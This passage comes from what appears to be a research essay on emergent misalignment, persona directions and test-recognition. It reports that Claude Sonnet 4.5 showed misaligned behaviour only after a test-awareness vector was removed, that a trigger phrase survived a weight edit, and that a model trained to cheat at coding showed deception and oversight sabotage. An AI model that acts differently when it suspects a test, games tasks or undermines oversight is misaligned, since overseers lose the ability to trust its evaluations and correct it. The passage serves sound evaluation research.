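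The evidence therefore best fits the view that the direction is a handle on several related features. A direction that adds up unlike features can still be a useful handle, as long as people use it on prompts similar to those they tested it on. To call the direction the mechanism, researchers would have to show which components write it and which read it, and that blocking these routes in a trained model ends the behaviour. They would also need to predict, for new datasets, which harmful behaviours will appear and on which questions. The persona account has made a start on prediction. In models trained on mixtures of good and bad examples, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, while the measured misalignment rate was still zero.

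### Models that recognise tests

All these rates come from tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of test questions as tests and always answers those well, but gives harmful answers to 10 per cent of the questions it treats as real. Its measured rate of harmful answers will be 1 per cent. If it treats every question from actual users as real, its rate in use will be 10 per cent. Both rates are correct, and they differ because the model treats a smaller proportion of questions as tests in use. More test questions of the same kind would only make the estimate of the 1 per cent rate more precise.

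Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that this can happen. Its misaligned behaviour appeared only after researchers subtracted the vector associated with recognising tests, so its original perfect score was weak evidence about how it behaves when it does not suspect a test. The rate of about 8 per cent measured after the subtraction isn't an estimate of its behaviour in use, because subtracting the vector may have had other effects.

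A behaviour can also depend on other cues in the prompt. After Nadaf edited a model's weights to remove the persona directions, a trigger phrase still shifted its preferences towards misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained another model to cheat on coding tasks. The model scored zero on their main misalignment test, but it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests.

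To claim that a model is aligned in general, or that a mechanism keeps it aligned, developers would need results on prompts that the model can't distinguish from real use. They would also need to report its behaviour separately for prompts it treats as likely tests and prompts it doesn't, and check that intervening on the proposed mechanism has the same effect in both cases.
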